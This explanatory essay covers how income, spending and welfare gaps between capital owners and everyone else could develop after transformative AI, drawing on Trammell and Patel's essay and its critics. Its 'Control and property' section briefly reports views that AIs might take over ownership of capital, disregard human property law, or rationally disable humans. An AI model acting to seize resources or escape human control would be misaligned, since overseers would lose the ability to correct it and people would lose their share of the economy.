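# Relative deprivation between capital owners and everyone else after transformative AI

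## Which gap, and between whom

People suffer relative deprivation when those they compare themselves with have something that they lack, want and feel entitled to. The idea comes from sociology. If artificial intelligence (AI) and robots could do nearly all work, most income would go to the people who own the machines, and little would be paid as wages. The owners would then have far more money than everyone else. It is less obvious that they would also live far better lives, because an economy that productive might leave everybody with plenty, and an extra million dollars does less for a billionaire than for a cleaner.

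In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe a September 2025 conference at Stanford whose organisers asked speakers to assume that transformative AI exists and work out what follows for their fields. One speaker, Pascual Restrepo, concluded that labour's share of income would approach zero even if people kept some economic role.

### The argument over *Capital in the 22nd Century*

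*Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, brought the question to a wider public. It starts from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality keeps growing across generations unless something like a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, when more machines made each worker more valuable and so raised wages, but probably right about a future in which machines need no workers. Without heavy redistribution, they expect nearly everything to end up with the people who are richest when the change comes, or their heirs, and within that group with whoever saves most.

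Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, replied in January 2026 with *AI and the Human Condition*. He asks whether it matters who owns the robots "if every material desire is already met", reasoning that an AI that can do every job can do it for everyone. He also doubts that paid work will vanish, since people want art, company and sex from other people and will pay more for a thing because a human made it. But he does not expect abundance to make anyone content, because he thinks happiness depends on comparison. As a boy in small-town Wisconsin, he gained some status from taking his first flight at about ten because many of his friends had never flown, whereas people on Instagram now compare themselves with strangers on private jets.

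The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, grants that extreme inequality follows from the essay's premises, then asks what harm it would do. He compares a man who has a million dollars and a nice apartment with one who has a galaxy, and asks, "What exactly are you going to do with the Andromeda galaxy?" Mowshowitz thinks people's absolute level of consumption matters most, though he admits that they often do mind what others have. He reports that Patel disagrees outright and would find it hard to justify the heirs of Google co-founder Larry Page owning galaxies, even if everyone else had a real income of $10 million a year. Mowshowitz would gladly accept that outcome, but he has a serious reservation that great wealth tends to turn into political power.

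To some extent these writers are discussing different things, and each could be right about their own subject. Trammell and Patel's forecast concerns wealth and income, Mowshowitz mostly discusses consumption, and Thompson moves from material wants to feelings.

### Capital, automation and utility

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropic grant-maker, defined it roughly this way in 2016. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, quote Karnofsky but also offer a stricter definition, in which unaided machines can do every economically valuable task better than people. The definitions differ because a technology can transform the economy and still leave most people in work, as steam power did.

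Trammell and Patel define full automation as the state in which machines are abundant and can make every good, or a close substitute for it, without human labour. They point out that people might still work in such an economy and that wages might even be very high. A human violinist could still fill concert halls, but most listeners would have to find a machine's performance close enough to hers that they do not spend ever more on human concerts as their incomes grow. Thompson's doubt about the end of work matters here, because if people insist on human violinists, barbers and podcasters, and spend ever more on them, then full automation in this sense has not arrived, however capable the machines are.

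Capital means everything productive apart from labour, such as the chair and scissors in a barber's shop. The capital share is the fraction of national income that goes to the owners of capital, and the labour share is the rest. If $20 of a $30 haircut goes to the barber and $10 goes to whoever owns the shop and its equipment, the capital share in that shop is a third. Trammell and Patel say the capital share across rich countries has historically moved between 20 and 40 per cent, and they expect full automation to raise it towards 100.

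Utility is the economist's number for how well a person's life goes, judged by that person's own preferences. Marginal utility is the extra utility from one more unit of spending, and it normally falls as spending rises. An extra $1,000 buys several weeks of food for a family with nothing, but only a slightly better hotel for a millionaire. Comparing the two gains requires the further assumption that a unit of utility means the same thing in both lives, which data on what people buy can't establish on its own.

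### Who counts as an owner

Capital owners live mainly on returns to assets, such as dividends, interest and rents. Non-owners live mainly on wages or transfers (payments from a government or charity). The two kinds of income are distributed very differently. Growiec and colleagues remark that everyone has one brain, but a person can accumulate capital without limit and leave it to her children.

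Many people belong partly to both groups. Gallup (2026) found in April that 60 per cent of American adults had money in a retirement savings plan, alone or with a spouse, and 39 per cent had none. Most people with retirement savings live on their wages while they work, so they are non-owners with some capital, and many become modest owners when they retire.

The typical stake is small, though. According to Trammell and Patel, the wealthiest 1 per cent of American households held 54 per cent of household-owned public shares in 2023, and the poorer half held 1 per cent. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) cites Federal Reserve figures showing that the top 1 per cent held 31.7 per cent of all household wealth in the third quarter of 2025. This was $55 trillion, nearly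 as much as the bottom 90 per cent held combined.

Homes also blur the line between capital owners and everyone else. Real estate makes up about half of what the poorer half of Americans own. A house is capital, since it yields somewhere to live, but Trammell and Patel argue that owning a cheap house is an almost uniquely bad way to profit from automation, because the house plays no part in making computers, robots or energy. So a family with $300,000 in a suburban house and a family with $300,000 in shares look equally rich today but could later be on opposite sides of the line.

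The line between owners and everyone else also depends on how fast assets grow. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, calculates in *Open Thread 415* that hundredfold growth would turn $25,000 of shares into $2.5 million, which is enough to live on. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, he imagines a more extreme case in which everyone receives a basic income of $50,000 a year and investments return a thousandfold in the first year. Someone who invests half of the payment has $25 million a year later, while a neighbour who spent it all has only the next payment. On those numbers, almost any non-owner could become an owner within a year if she could buy the assets that were growing. But she may well be unable to. Trammell and Patel expect many of the fastest-growing firms to stay private, where only large investors can buy in.

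### Four gaps

The wealth gap is the difference in what owners and non-owners have at a given moment. The spending gap is the difference in what they buy over a year, and it can be far smaller because the very rich reinvest much of what they earn. Both are money gaps, as is the income gap. The economist Tom Holden, in a reply that Mowshowitz reports, says that people care about inequality in consumption, not in wealth. The welfare gap is the difference in how well the two groups' lives go, as measured by utility. Felt deprivation is a state of mind in the non-owners, and it may track any of the other gaps or none of them.

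The same change can widen one gap and narrow another. Suppose a non-owner lives on wages and an owner lives on dividends. After full automation, the non-owner loses her job, and a generous government transfer replaces her pay. For simplicity, prices stay the same in this example.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Non-owner's wealth | nothing | nothing |
| Owner's wealth | $10 million | $1 billion |
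| Non-owner's yearly spending | $50,000 | $1 million |
| Owner's yearly spending | $400,000 | $4 million |

The wealth gap has grown a hundredfold. The spending gap has grown in dollars, from $350,000 to $3 million, but the ratio has halved, from 8:1 to 4:1. If each doubling of a person's spending adds one point to their utility, the welfare gap has shrunk from three points to two, because 8:1 is three doublings and 4:1 is two. The table doesn't show how the non-owner feels. She may be delighted to spend twenty times what she used to. Or she may never have thought about the owner while she had a job and colleagues, and may now see every day a fortune that he did nothing to earn.

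This argument depends heavily on the rule about doublings, which not everyone would accept. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040*, a scenario that ends with wealth from before the change reflected in permanent claims on resources in space. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises an objection based on lifespans. It concedes that extra rooms in a mansion soon stop adding much, but says that extra years of life may not, and that in the very long run the energy a person controls could determine how long she lives. Someone with a thousand galaxies might then live about a thousand times as long as someone with one. If that is right, much of the wealth gap would carry over into the welfare gap.

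### What relative deprivation means

The British sociologist W. G. Runciman set out the classic definition of relative deprivation in 1966. *Relative Deprivation and the Gini Coefficient* (Yitzhaki 1979) quotes his definition, under which a person is relatively deprived of something when she does not have it, sees somebody else as having it, wants it, and sees it as feasible that she should have it. The "somebody else" may be her own past self, or the self she expected to become. She only has to believe that the other person has the thing, and she may be wrong. In Runciman's example, the more colleagues a man sees promoted when he is not, the more comparisons he has to feel bad about. Yitzhaki built on this idea with an index that adds up the gaps between a person's income and the incomes above it.

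Later psychologists shifted the emphasis from feasibility to desert. Smith and Huo (2014), in *Relative Deprivation*, say that relative deprivation occurs when people compare themselves with someone better off and conclude that their own disadvantage is undeserved. The two definitions often pick out the same people in ordinary workplaces, but they might not after full automation. A non-owner with no wage and no savings may see no feasible way to own a galaxy, in which case she is not deprived of one by Runciman's test. She could still be bitterly deprived by Smith and Huo's, because the owner's fortune would depend on what he or his parents happened to own when full automation arrived. Trammell and Patel say that income in such a world would have almost nothing to do with merit.

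Relative deprivation differs from poverty measured against a fixed standard, by which a hungry person is poor even if all her neighbours are hungry too. It also differs from inequality, which is a fact about a distribution and exists whether or not anyone notices it. Smith and Huo mention sanitation workers in Cambridge, Massachusetts, who regularly collected rubbish from wealthy homes but did not see the homeowners as a relevant comparison for their own pay. The workers apparently did not feel deprived, even though the inequality was plain. The reverse case already occurs in the AI industry. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Alexander describes well-off people in Silicon Valley who worry about falling into a "permanent underclass", by which they mean being merely rich while others become oligarchs.

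### Control and property

The question assumes that people stay in control of AI and that governments and courts keep honouring property claims from before the change. Growiec and colleagues make the first assumption explicit by limiting their policy conclusions to AI aligned with human aims. Mowshowitz lists both among the premises that Trammell and Patel leave unstated, and he expects them to fail. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who sees no reason why a superintelligence would care about human property law, and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and says that ownership has not held up through changes this large in the past. Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, commented under the original essay that AIs will probably come to own the capital and that the human share will fall to roughly zero. Thompson finds it odd to imagine such capable AI still subject to human control and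 the property laws of 2025. *On Owning Galaxies*, a LessWrong post, attributes the view that these assumptions will hold to a lack of imagination.

Alexander, replying under *On Owning Galaxies*, defends the survival of property only as one scenario among many. He thinks that if AIs follow their makers' specifications, and those specifications tell them to obey the law, the old economic order could grow into the new one with money still worth something. Others would change the law to make this more likely. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue from game theory that, under present law, humans and AIs would each do best to disable the other, although the conflict would badly hurt both sides. They propose letting AIs make contracts and hold property. Guive Assadi argues similarly in *The case for AI property rights* that an AI with property has something to lose if expropriation becomes normal. Mowshowitz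 replies that AIs with property rights will end up owning nearly everything, even if nobody takes what humans already have. Human owners and non-owners might then be hard to tell apart. In Growiec and colleagues' model, income kept by an autonomous AI works exactly like income paid to foreigners, so neither group of humans receives any of it.

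## How far the gap in income and wealth could widen

Suppose people do keep control of AI, and courts go on honouring property claims. The size of the money gap then depends on how much of national income goes to capital and on who holds that capital. Trammell and Patel argue for an extreme outcome in five steps:

1. Until now capital and labour have needed each other, so wages rose when the rich accumulated capital.
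2. Full automation turns capital into a substitute for labour.
3. The capital share then rises towards 1.
4. Income goes to people in proportion to the assets they own.
5. The richest save more and earn higher returns, so the gap keeps growing.

The argument could fail at one of these steps and still leave a money gap much wider than today's.

### Hammers and hands

A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so if the rich accumulate hammers faster than the number of workers grows, each hammer earns less and each worker earns more. Trammell and Patel compare the rich to people who own all the oases in a desert. One owner who digs a new oasis gets richer, but if they all dig until water is plentiful, the price of water falls by more than the supply rises, and their combined income drops.

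Economists measure this effect with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which firms change their ratio of capital to labour when the relative price of the two changes by 1 per cent. Brian Albrecht's *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) gives an example in which wages rise 10 per cent relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20 per cent more equipment per worker, which is an elasticity of 2. An elasticity of exactly 1 keeps capital's and labour's shares of income constant however much capital accumulates, a result that Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) traces to Cobb and Douglas.

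Suppose capital starts with a third of national income, technology stays the same, and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is a constant σ. The ratio of capital income to labour income is then proportional to (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ), where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour.

| Elasticity (σ) | Capital share after capital per worker grows 100-fold | Capital share after it grows 10,000-fold |
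|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 83% | 98% |

Nothing like the outcome in the top row has happened, even though most estimates put the elasticity below 1. The usual explanation is that inventions have mostly made workers more productive, which has the same effect on the shares as adding workers.

The evidence is mostly against Piketty's view that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour had been above 1 for centuries. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. They say Piketty's evidence comes from Britain and France in the mid-twentieth century, when capital was unusually low relative to output and capital's share of income dipped. If the elasticity had been below 1, that share should have risen. But both countries also regulated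 capital heavily in those years, which could explain the dip.

It is less clear whether the labour share has already begun to fall. Trammell and Patel mention a recent capital share as high as 44 per cent in American business outside farming. On a June 2026 podcast with Patel and Trammell, the economist Alex Imas said accounting changes might explain the apparent fall. He cited a paper that keeps the accounting constant and finds no fall.

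### Machines that build machines

Past elasticities of substitution between capital and labour are a poor guide to an economy in which machines can do everything. Trammell told Patel that in one sense nobody has fully automated anything yet. Capital's share in American computers and electronics has stayed at around 50 per cent, counting the work that went into the machines and materials as well as the final assembly. Once machines can mine the ore, build the factory and assemble the laptop, capital's share can rise to 100 per cent. An owner who adds robots then no longer runs short of workers, so the additional robots keep earning a return.

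Albrecht finds it plausible that AI will raise the capital share, but he thinks Trammell and Patel conclude without justification that it will reach 100 per cent. He argues that this requires either human work to become worthless or capital to grow without limit, until its income dwarfs whatever workers still earn. Capital grows without limit only if an extra machine always earns more each year than the return savers demand for waiting plus the value the machine loses. Albrecht puts the return savers demand at about 3 per cent and says the loss in value could be 30 per cent for advanced AI hardware, because each new model makes the last one obsolete. Returns would then have to stay above 33 per cent forever. If they ever fell below that, accumulation would stop and the capital share would settle, perhaps at 70 or 80 per cent.

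The 33 per cent figure probably overstates the obstacle. A chip becomes obsolete because the same money now buys a better one, so an owner who replaces it ends up with more computing power. Shortages of land, energy or materials seem a more serious reason for growth to stop. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources receive about 5 per cent of world income. They think this share may stay low for a long time, though they expect it to approach 100 per cent once people have filled the world with solar panels and robot factories. But the rent on land and minerals also goes to owners, so a shortage of copper, for example, would slow the economy without obviously helping anyone who lives on wages.

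### Work that people want from other people

Trammell has himself built a model in which the opposite happens and human work ends up with nearly all spending. It appears in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay for a research organisation. People in the model consume things that machines make (K) and things that only people can provide (L), such as concerts with human performers. A person's utility is

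u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)).

In this model, machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of utility and human-made goods only up to 1, so people have no strong taste for human work and could live well without it.

But the marginal utility of machine-made goods is 10e^(−K), which collapses as K grows, while the marginal utility of human work is e^(−L), which stays put if L cannot grow. Prices follow marginal utilities, since otherwise buyers would gain by switching from one good to the other. If each person has one unit of human work to consume, spending divides like this:

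| Machine-made goods per person | Share of spending on human work |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

Like the oasis owners, the owners of the machines have far more to sell, but each doubling of the quantity eventually cuts the price by more than half, so their revenue falls. Trammell notes that the same thing happens whenever the utility from machine-made goods has an upper limit. Human work is also a luxury in this model. When there are five units of machine-made goods per person, someone with less than about 38 per cent of the average budget buys no human work, while a very rich person spends about five-sixths of their budget on it.

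Most growth models rule out by assumption the possibility that labour keeps a high share of income because richer people spend a larger share of their budgets on human services. People in these models usually have homothetic preferences, which means that rich and poor divide their budgets among goods in the same proportions, so nothing is a luxury. The models also tend to treat machines and consumer goods as a single "output". Labour then keeps a high share only if it remains necessary for making machines, which is much less plausible than people continuing to want human singers.

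In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects human work to keep a substantial share of income, though not necessarily its present one. His "relational sector" is the part of the economy where a human's involvement is part of the product, and it includes teachers, nurses, therapists and waiters as well as artists. Farming employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 per cent now, because people can only eat so much, so they spent the savings on other things. Imas cites an estimate by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that rising incomes account for over 75 per cent of such shifts between sectors. In 2022 the top fifth of American households by income spent about 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth overall, and the ratio was much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

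He also has some experimental evidence that people value human involvement for its own sake. In his study with Graelin Mandel, people bid 44 per cent more for a human-made art print when it was the only copy, but only 21 per cent more when the print was made with AI. Less controlled evidence comes from Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making and cut staff, then decided this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas per shop.

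Trammell doubts this mainly because people keep inventing new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have used the same formula to predict that singers would eventually receive nearly all spending, since nobody wants an endless supply of horses, cheese and yurts. Singers receive almost none of it today, because people buy cars and smartphones. Similarly, original Coca-Cola had over half of American soft-drink sales in 1940 and has under a fifth today. Its rivals brought out hundreds of different drinks rather than flooding the market with a single alternative, which would have become nearly worthless.

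Joachim Hubmer's 2023 study of the American labour share comes close to testing this. According to Forethought, Hubmer found that richer people spend a larger fraction of their budgets on labour-intensive goods, and that capital goods had become cheaper relative to consumer goods. Both should have raised the labour share, as they do in Trammell's model, but it fell, which Hubmer attributes to technology that made capital more useful. He used a fixed list of 362 goods, so the explanation based on new products is Trammell's own. Imas reads the same study as support for a milder conclusion, that demand can keep shifting towards human work while labour's overall share declines. The data fit both readings, since a decline over a few decades doesn't establish where the share will end up.

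The time that human services take could also limit demand for them. Trammell considers the formula u = (1 − L)·N(1 − e^(−K)) + L, where L is now the fraction of her time that a person spends on human-provided entertainment and N is the quality of the machine-made kind. Once N(1 − e^(−K)) exceeds 1, she enjoys an hour of machine-made entertainment more than an hour with a human performer, so she would decline the human performance even if it were free. Many people already prefer driverless taxis and would not switch back if the driver worked for nothing. Trammell adds that human work would have to compete for spending with other scarce things, such as natural beaches, and with goods that people buy to win contests, such as weapons and lawyers.

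Imas replied under his own essay that singers are the wrong example. Most jobs in his relational sector combine dull tasks with human contact, and he thinks people will still pay for the contact after machines take over the rest. A doctor, for example, might do no paperwork and only explain the diagnosis. Imas says sectors of this kind already employ nearly 50 million Americans. He also sees evidence for his view in rich people today, who buy human service despite having many automated alternatives. Trammell answered that today's middle class arguably spends less on human service than the medieval rich did, despite being richer, and that tomorrow's middle class could likewise spend less than today's billionaires.

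The two disagree largely about why people pay for a nurse or a teacher. If people pay because no machine can do the job, spending will shift away from human workers when one can, but much of it will stay if people want a human nurse. Current spending can't show which is true, since few patients have had the choice. Imas proposes asking people how much extra they would pay to keep a human in each task of a job, and he told Patel that nobody has the data yet.

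Even if Imas is right, the income gap could still grow enormously. Trammell points out that the labour share could stay high because a few top entertainers earn so much, while everyone else's wages shrink relative to the economy. Owners can also use only a limited amount of human service, such as hand-cooked dinners. If non-owners have little money to hire each other, a great many cooks will be competing to serve the owners.

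### Rising wages with a falling labour share

Wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls and the income gap between workers and capital owners widens greatly. If output per worker rises from $100,000 to $1 million while labour's share falls from 60 per cent to 10 per cent, the average wage rises from $60,000 to $100,000. Income from capital rises from $40,000 to $900,000 per worker.

Autor and Kausik (2026) argue that a decline in the labour share is more likely to raise wages than to lower them. They prove that, in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per worker. In the textbook Cobb-Douglas case, the wage is s·k^(1−s), where s is the labour share and k is capital per worker in suitable units. If k is 100, a labour share of 60 per cent gives a wage of 3.8. Cutting the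 share to 22 per cent raises the wage to 8.0, because production then relies more on capital, which is plentiful. At 5 per cent the wage is only 4.0, and it keeps falling as the share shrinks further. At a given level of capital, workers therefore gain from some automation but lose from too much, though the turning point moves as capital accumulates.

Trammell thinks wages would probably rise under full automation in the simplest models, since people would still have a comparative advantage over robots in some work and could gain from trade. Italians, he says, earn more than they would if they were the only people in the world. But he doesn't rule out wages of zero. Patel suggests this could happen if factories were designed around machines that think thousands of times faster than people, because fitting a human in might be too much trouble, however little she charged. So the income gap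 is much easier to predict than the wage, because owners pull ahead if the capital share rises, whether or not non-owners earn more than they do now.

### Who holds the assets

Once most income comes from assets, the distribution of assets largely determines the distribution of income. Economists often measure both with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel give the United States a Gini of 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. The wealth figure is uncertain. They first used 0.83, from a 2023 report by the bank UBS, but revised it in January 2026 after the report went offline.

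Shares are more unequally held than wealth in general. The top 1 per cent of households hold 54 per cent of public shares, the next 9 per cent hold 39 per cent, the next 40 per cent hold 6 per cent and the poorer half hold 1 per cent. If everyone within each group held the same amount, the Gini coefficient would be 0.9. The true figure is almost certainly higher, because holdings within the top 1 per cent are very unequal too. In 2022, 42 per cent of Americans had no shares at all.

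If all income went to capital and every kind of asset did equally well, the income Gini would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If the capital share stopped at 70 per cent, as in Albrecht's intermediate case, the Gini would reach roughly 0.6, assuming that capital now gets a third of income, capital income is as concentrated as wealth, and the same people stay at the top.

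But company shares would presumably pay larger dividends, while the houses that poorer families own would gain little. Trammell and Patel therefore think the income Gini could be closer to 0.95.

*Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2021) argues that ordinary automation can widen the gap in a similar way long before machines do everything. Automation raises the demand for capital, and if people will supply more capital only for a higher return, the return stays higher permanently. Large fortunes then grow faster. Some of the gain from automation goes to their owners instead of to workers, which could also leave wages stagnant.

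The gap also depends on how much of the gain goes to the owners of AI companies in particular. Imas contrasts electricity, whose benefits went mostly to the people and firms that used it, with social media, whose profits went to the platforms. If AI is like electricity, an ordinary index fund would capture much of the gain, because every surviving company would be using AI. If a few companies keep the profits, people with modest savings and no stake in those companies could miss most of the growth.

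The gap between countries could also widen. For about 75 years the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they had plenty of underused workers who became much more productive with imported machines and methods. After full automation, extra workers would no longer be an advantage. To a first approximation, Trammell and Patel expect each country's income per person to stay in proportion to the capital per person it started with. A wage-earner in Nigeria might then own no capital and live in a country that owns little, so her government would have less to give her.

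### Saving and returns

Unequal ownership alone creates a wide income gap that stays about the same size. Trammell and Patel say the gap would stabilise if everyone faced the same tax rate, suffered no shocks to their wealth, saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return. They particularly doubt that people would save at the same rate or earn the same return.

Rich people have historically saved a larger fraction of their income, and this widens the gap much more when returns are high. Suppose two owners start with equal fortunes, and one saves 90 per cent of his income while the other saves half. At a return of 5 per cent a year, the first is about 2.6 times as rich as the second after fifty years. At 30 per cent, he is about 143 times as rich. Full automation also prevents their accumulation from pushing returns down and wages up, as it would have done before.

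Investors also earn different returns. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010, which he attributed to better managers and a wider choice of investments. Trammell and Patel add that small investors mostly can't buy private corporate capital, and that its share of all American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. They expect that share to keep rising as more of a firm's value comes from technology that outsiders find hard to assess.

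Trammell was less worried about this by June 2026. He told Patel that private firms still make up well under 20 per cent of the market value of American companies of any size. He also said that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably go public before long, and that investing in the whole market would most likely keep getting easier. AI might also give small savers the same advice as rich ones. If so, differences in how much people save would matter more than differences in the returns they earn.

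One reason to doubt that a few savers could end up with everything is that it hasn't happened so far. John D. Rockefeller's descendants, for example, do not own the American economy. Patel thinks this is partly because, before index funds, it was very hard to make a family fortune grow as fast as the economy. Heirs or foundations also spent the money. Imas thinks people usually pursue great wealth to win admiration, so at some point they stop accumulating it and fund things such as libraries.

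Trammell and Patel reply that these checks might disappear. Owners could live much longer, or leave their money in trusts that prevent heirs from spending it. They also argue that a few people who never tire of accumulating could be enough to widen the gap, because their wealth will outgrow everyone else's. Patel's example is Elon Musk, with his plans for industry on the Moon. When Patel and Trammell made this case on the podcast, Imas did not dispute that a few exceptions could be enough.

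The argument is convincing about where wealth would end up if nothing interrupted the process for a very long time. But much of the widening would be among capital owners. A retired teacher living comfortably on her shares would fall ever further behind the most patient billionaires. A neighbour with no assets would also fall behind them, but the gap between him and the teacher need not grow if his transfers keep pace with her dividends.

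### Wealth that nobody spends

Tom Holden's objection, that people care about inequality in consumption and not in wealth, applies most strongly to these savers, because someone who reinvests everything lives no better for it. The Nobel-winning economist Kenneth Arrow made much the same reply to Piketty a decade earlier, in Crooked Timber's *Which inequalities matter and which taxes are appropriate?* (2015). Patel observes that Mark Zuckerberg spends money on martial arts instructors and on dancers for his wife's birthday, but that most of his fortune is Meta stock.

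An owner with $1 billion that earns 30 per cent a year would have an income of $300 million, 600 times that of a non-owner who receives $500,000 a year from the government and saves nothing. If the owner spent 5 per cent of that income, he would spend $15 million, 30 times as much as the non-owner. Measured by spending, the gap in living standards would therefore be a twentieth of the income gap. The ratio of their wealth is undefined because the non-owner has none.

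Saving may only postpone the difference in spending. Econlib (2015) defines wealth, correctly measured, as the present value of all future consumption by the owner, his heirs and anyone he gives money to. The owner in the example reinvests $285 million in the first year, so if he keeps the same habits, his spending grows by 28.5 per cent a year and reaches about $184 million after ten years. That is 368 times the non-owner's spending if her transfer stays at $500,000, but the ratio stays at 30 if the transfer grows as fast as his fortune. A growing wealth gap widens the spending gap only if owners eventually spend on themselves and transfers fail to keep up. If an owner gives his fortune to poor people, his savings fund their consumption.

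Unspent wealth may still be worth something to its owner. Some Econlib readers argued that it gives people security and peace of mind, and the author agreed. A Crooked Timber commenter cited the Koch brothers, American industrialists who fund political candidates, to argue that a measure of ordinary consumption leaves out what money buys in politics. Trammell and Patel also worry about political and military power, and Trammell notes that some people enjoy owning more than their rivals even if they never sell. Spending is still a better starting point than wealth for measuring the welfare gap. An owner with $1 trillion who spends $1 million a year has roughly the same material standard of living as a neighbour who gets $1 million a year from the government, although the owner could choose to spend more at any time.

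## Diminishing marginal utility when the list of goods does not change

Owners who spend freely on themselves could still live only slightly better than everyone else, because each extra dollar usually improves a person's life less than the one before it. A family whose income rises from $50,000 a year to $5 million can buy a better house, better medical care and years of free time. An owner whose income rises from $5 million to $50 billion could already afford all of these. On this argument, growth helps non-owners a great deal and owners very little, so the welfare gap narrows even as the spending gap grows much larger.

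The argument from diminishing marginal utility works best if the list of goods stays the same, so that a richer person can only buy more of what already exists. Even then, growth widens the welfare gap between capital owners and everyone else if marginal utility falls slowly enough.

### Curvature and the welfare gap

Economists usually describe the speed with a single number, the curvature θ (theta). If c is a person's yearly spending, her utility is

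u(c) = (c^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ),

or the natural logarithm of c when θ is exactly 1. Marginal utility is then c^(−θ), so a 1 per cent rise in spending makes the next dollar worth about θ per cent less. Doubling someone's spending halves the value of her next dollar if θ is 1 and quarters it if θ is 2. The formula gives a cleaner and a billionaire the same θ, which makes the algebra easy but may well be false.

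Suppose one unit of spending is $50,000 a year. Before full automation, a non-owner spends 1 unit and an owner spends 100, or $5 million. Afterwards, the non-owner spends 100 units and the owner spends 1,000,000, or $50 billion. Both have become much richer, and the ratio of the owner's spending to the non-owner's has grown from 100 to 10,000.

| Curvature | Utility | Welfare gap before | Welfare gap after |
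|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 1/2 | 2(√c − 1) | 18 | 1,980 |
| θ = 1 | ln c | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| θ = 2 | 1 − 1/c | 0.99 | 0.01 |

With θ = 1/2, the non-owner's utility rises from 0 to 18 and the owner's rises from 2(10 − 1) = 18 to 1,998, so the gap grows from 18 to 1,980. With log utility, the gap is the logarithm of the ratio between their spending, so it doubles from ln 100 to ln 10,000. With θ = 2, the non-owner's utility rises from 0 to 0.99 and the owner's from 0.99 to 0.999999, so the gap shrinks about a hundredfold. The units differ from row to row, so a gap of 18 in the top row isn't eighteen times as bad as a gap of 0.99 in the bottom one.

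The remaining gap in the bottom row is only 0.01, which is what someone living on $50,000 a year would gain from a raise of about $505.

In this example, the welfare gap narrows if θ is above about 1.10 and widens if θ is below that, so the threshold is close to log utility (θ = 1). The threshold depends on how much each person's spending grows. With log utility, the gap narrows only if non-owners' spending grows by a larger percentage than owners'.

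### The limit when θ is above 1

When θ is above 1, utility has a ceiling of 1/(θ − 1), which is 1 in the bottom row of the table. The owner's utility is always below this ceiling, so it can't exceed the non-owner's by more than the distance between her utility and the ceiling. That distance is c^(1−θ)/(θ − 1), where c is her spending. If she spends 100 units and θ is 2, the owner's utility can't exceed hers by more than 0.01, whether he spends $50 billion or $50 trillion.

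For the same reason, the welfare gap depends far more on the non-owner's spending than on the owner's. If she stayed at 1 unit while he went from 100 to 1,000,000, the gap would grow only from 0.99 to just under 1. If she lost her job and fell to half a unit, her distance from the ceiling would double to 2, and the gap would roughly double even if the owner gained nothing. So the argument for a narrowing welfare gap depends on non-owners having much more to spend, from wages or transfers.

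In the Forethought essay, Trammell gives a reason to expect a ceiling on utility, whatever θ is at today's incomes. He imagines that everyone has warehouses full of luxury cars, clothes and food, with robots that cook better than the best chefs. He argues that anyone who likes concerts even a little would then prefer one concert ticket to another doubling of everything else. Log utility implies that the next doubling is always worth 0.69 units, however full the warehouses are, so at some point it would have to be worth more than the ticket. Trammell's intuition is persuasive for ordinary goods that already exist, though new goods could raise the ceiling.

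### Estimates of θ

Economists mostly infer θ from choices, many of which involve risk. Suppose a new job offers a fifty-fifty chance of doubling a woman's income for life or cutting it by a third. If θ is 2, she is indifferent between this job and one that guarantees her present income, because the possible gain in utility equals the possible loss. With log utility, she would take the risky job, and would refuse it only if the possible cut were more than half.

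*Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited* (Kimball, Reck and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers that 278 Americans gave to questions like this by telephone in 2005. Researchers called 207 of them again six months later, which helped to separate real preferences from careless answers. The average θ for these large gambles was 6.6. When the possible gain was only 20 per cent of income, the average rose to 24.4. A single constant-curvature function can't produce both numbers, so people's dislike of risk must come partly from something other than the falling value of extra money.

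In a question closer to the welfare gap, Kimball and colleagues also asked which would make a bigger difference, $1,000 to a family with the respondent's income or $4,000 to a family with twice that income. Someone who thinks the two gifts would matter equally has a θ of 2, and someone who thinks it would take $8,000 to matter as much to the richer family has a θ of 3. The average θ was about 3.0, or about 2.3 when the other family had half the respondent's income instead of double. Kimball and colleagues suspect that people favoured families like their own, which would push the two averages in opposite directions, and they think the true value is between them.

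The median θ was only 0.6 for questions about spending now or later, but 13.2 for questions to parents about supporting grown children, which fewer than 100 people answered. Kimball and colleagues conclude that no single number can describe every way the value of money falls. The question about two families seems the most relevant to the welfare gap, since it asks directly what money does for people with different incomes. But the answers are opinions about other people's lives, and respondents' sense of fairness may have influenced them.

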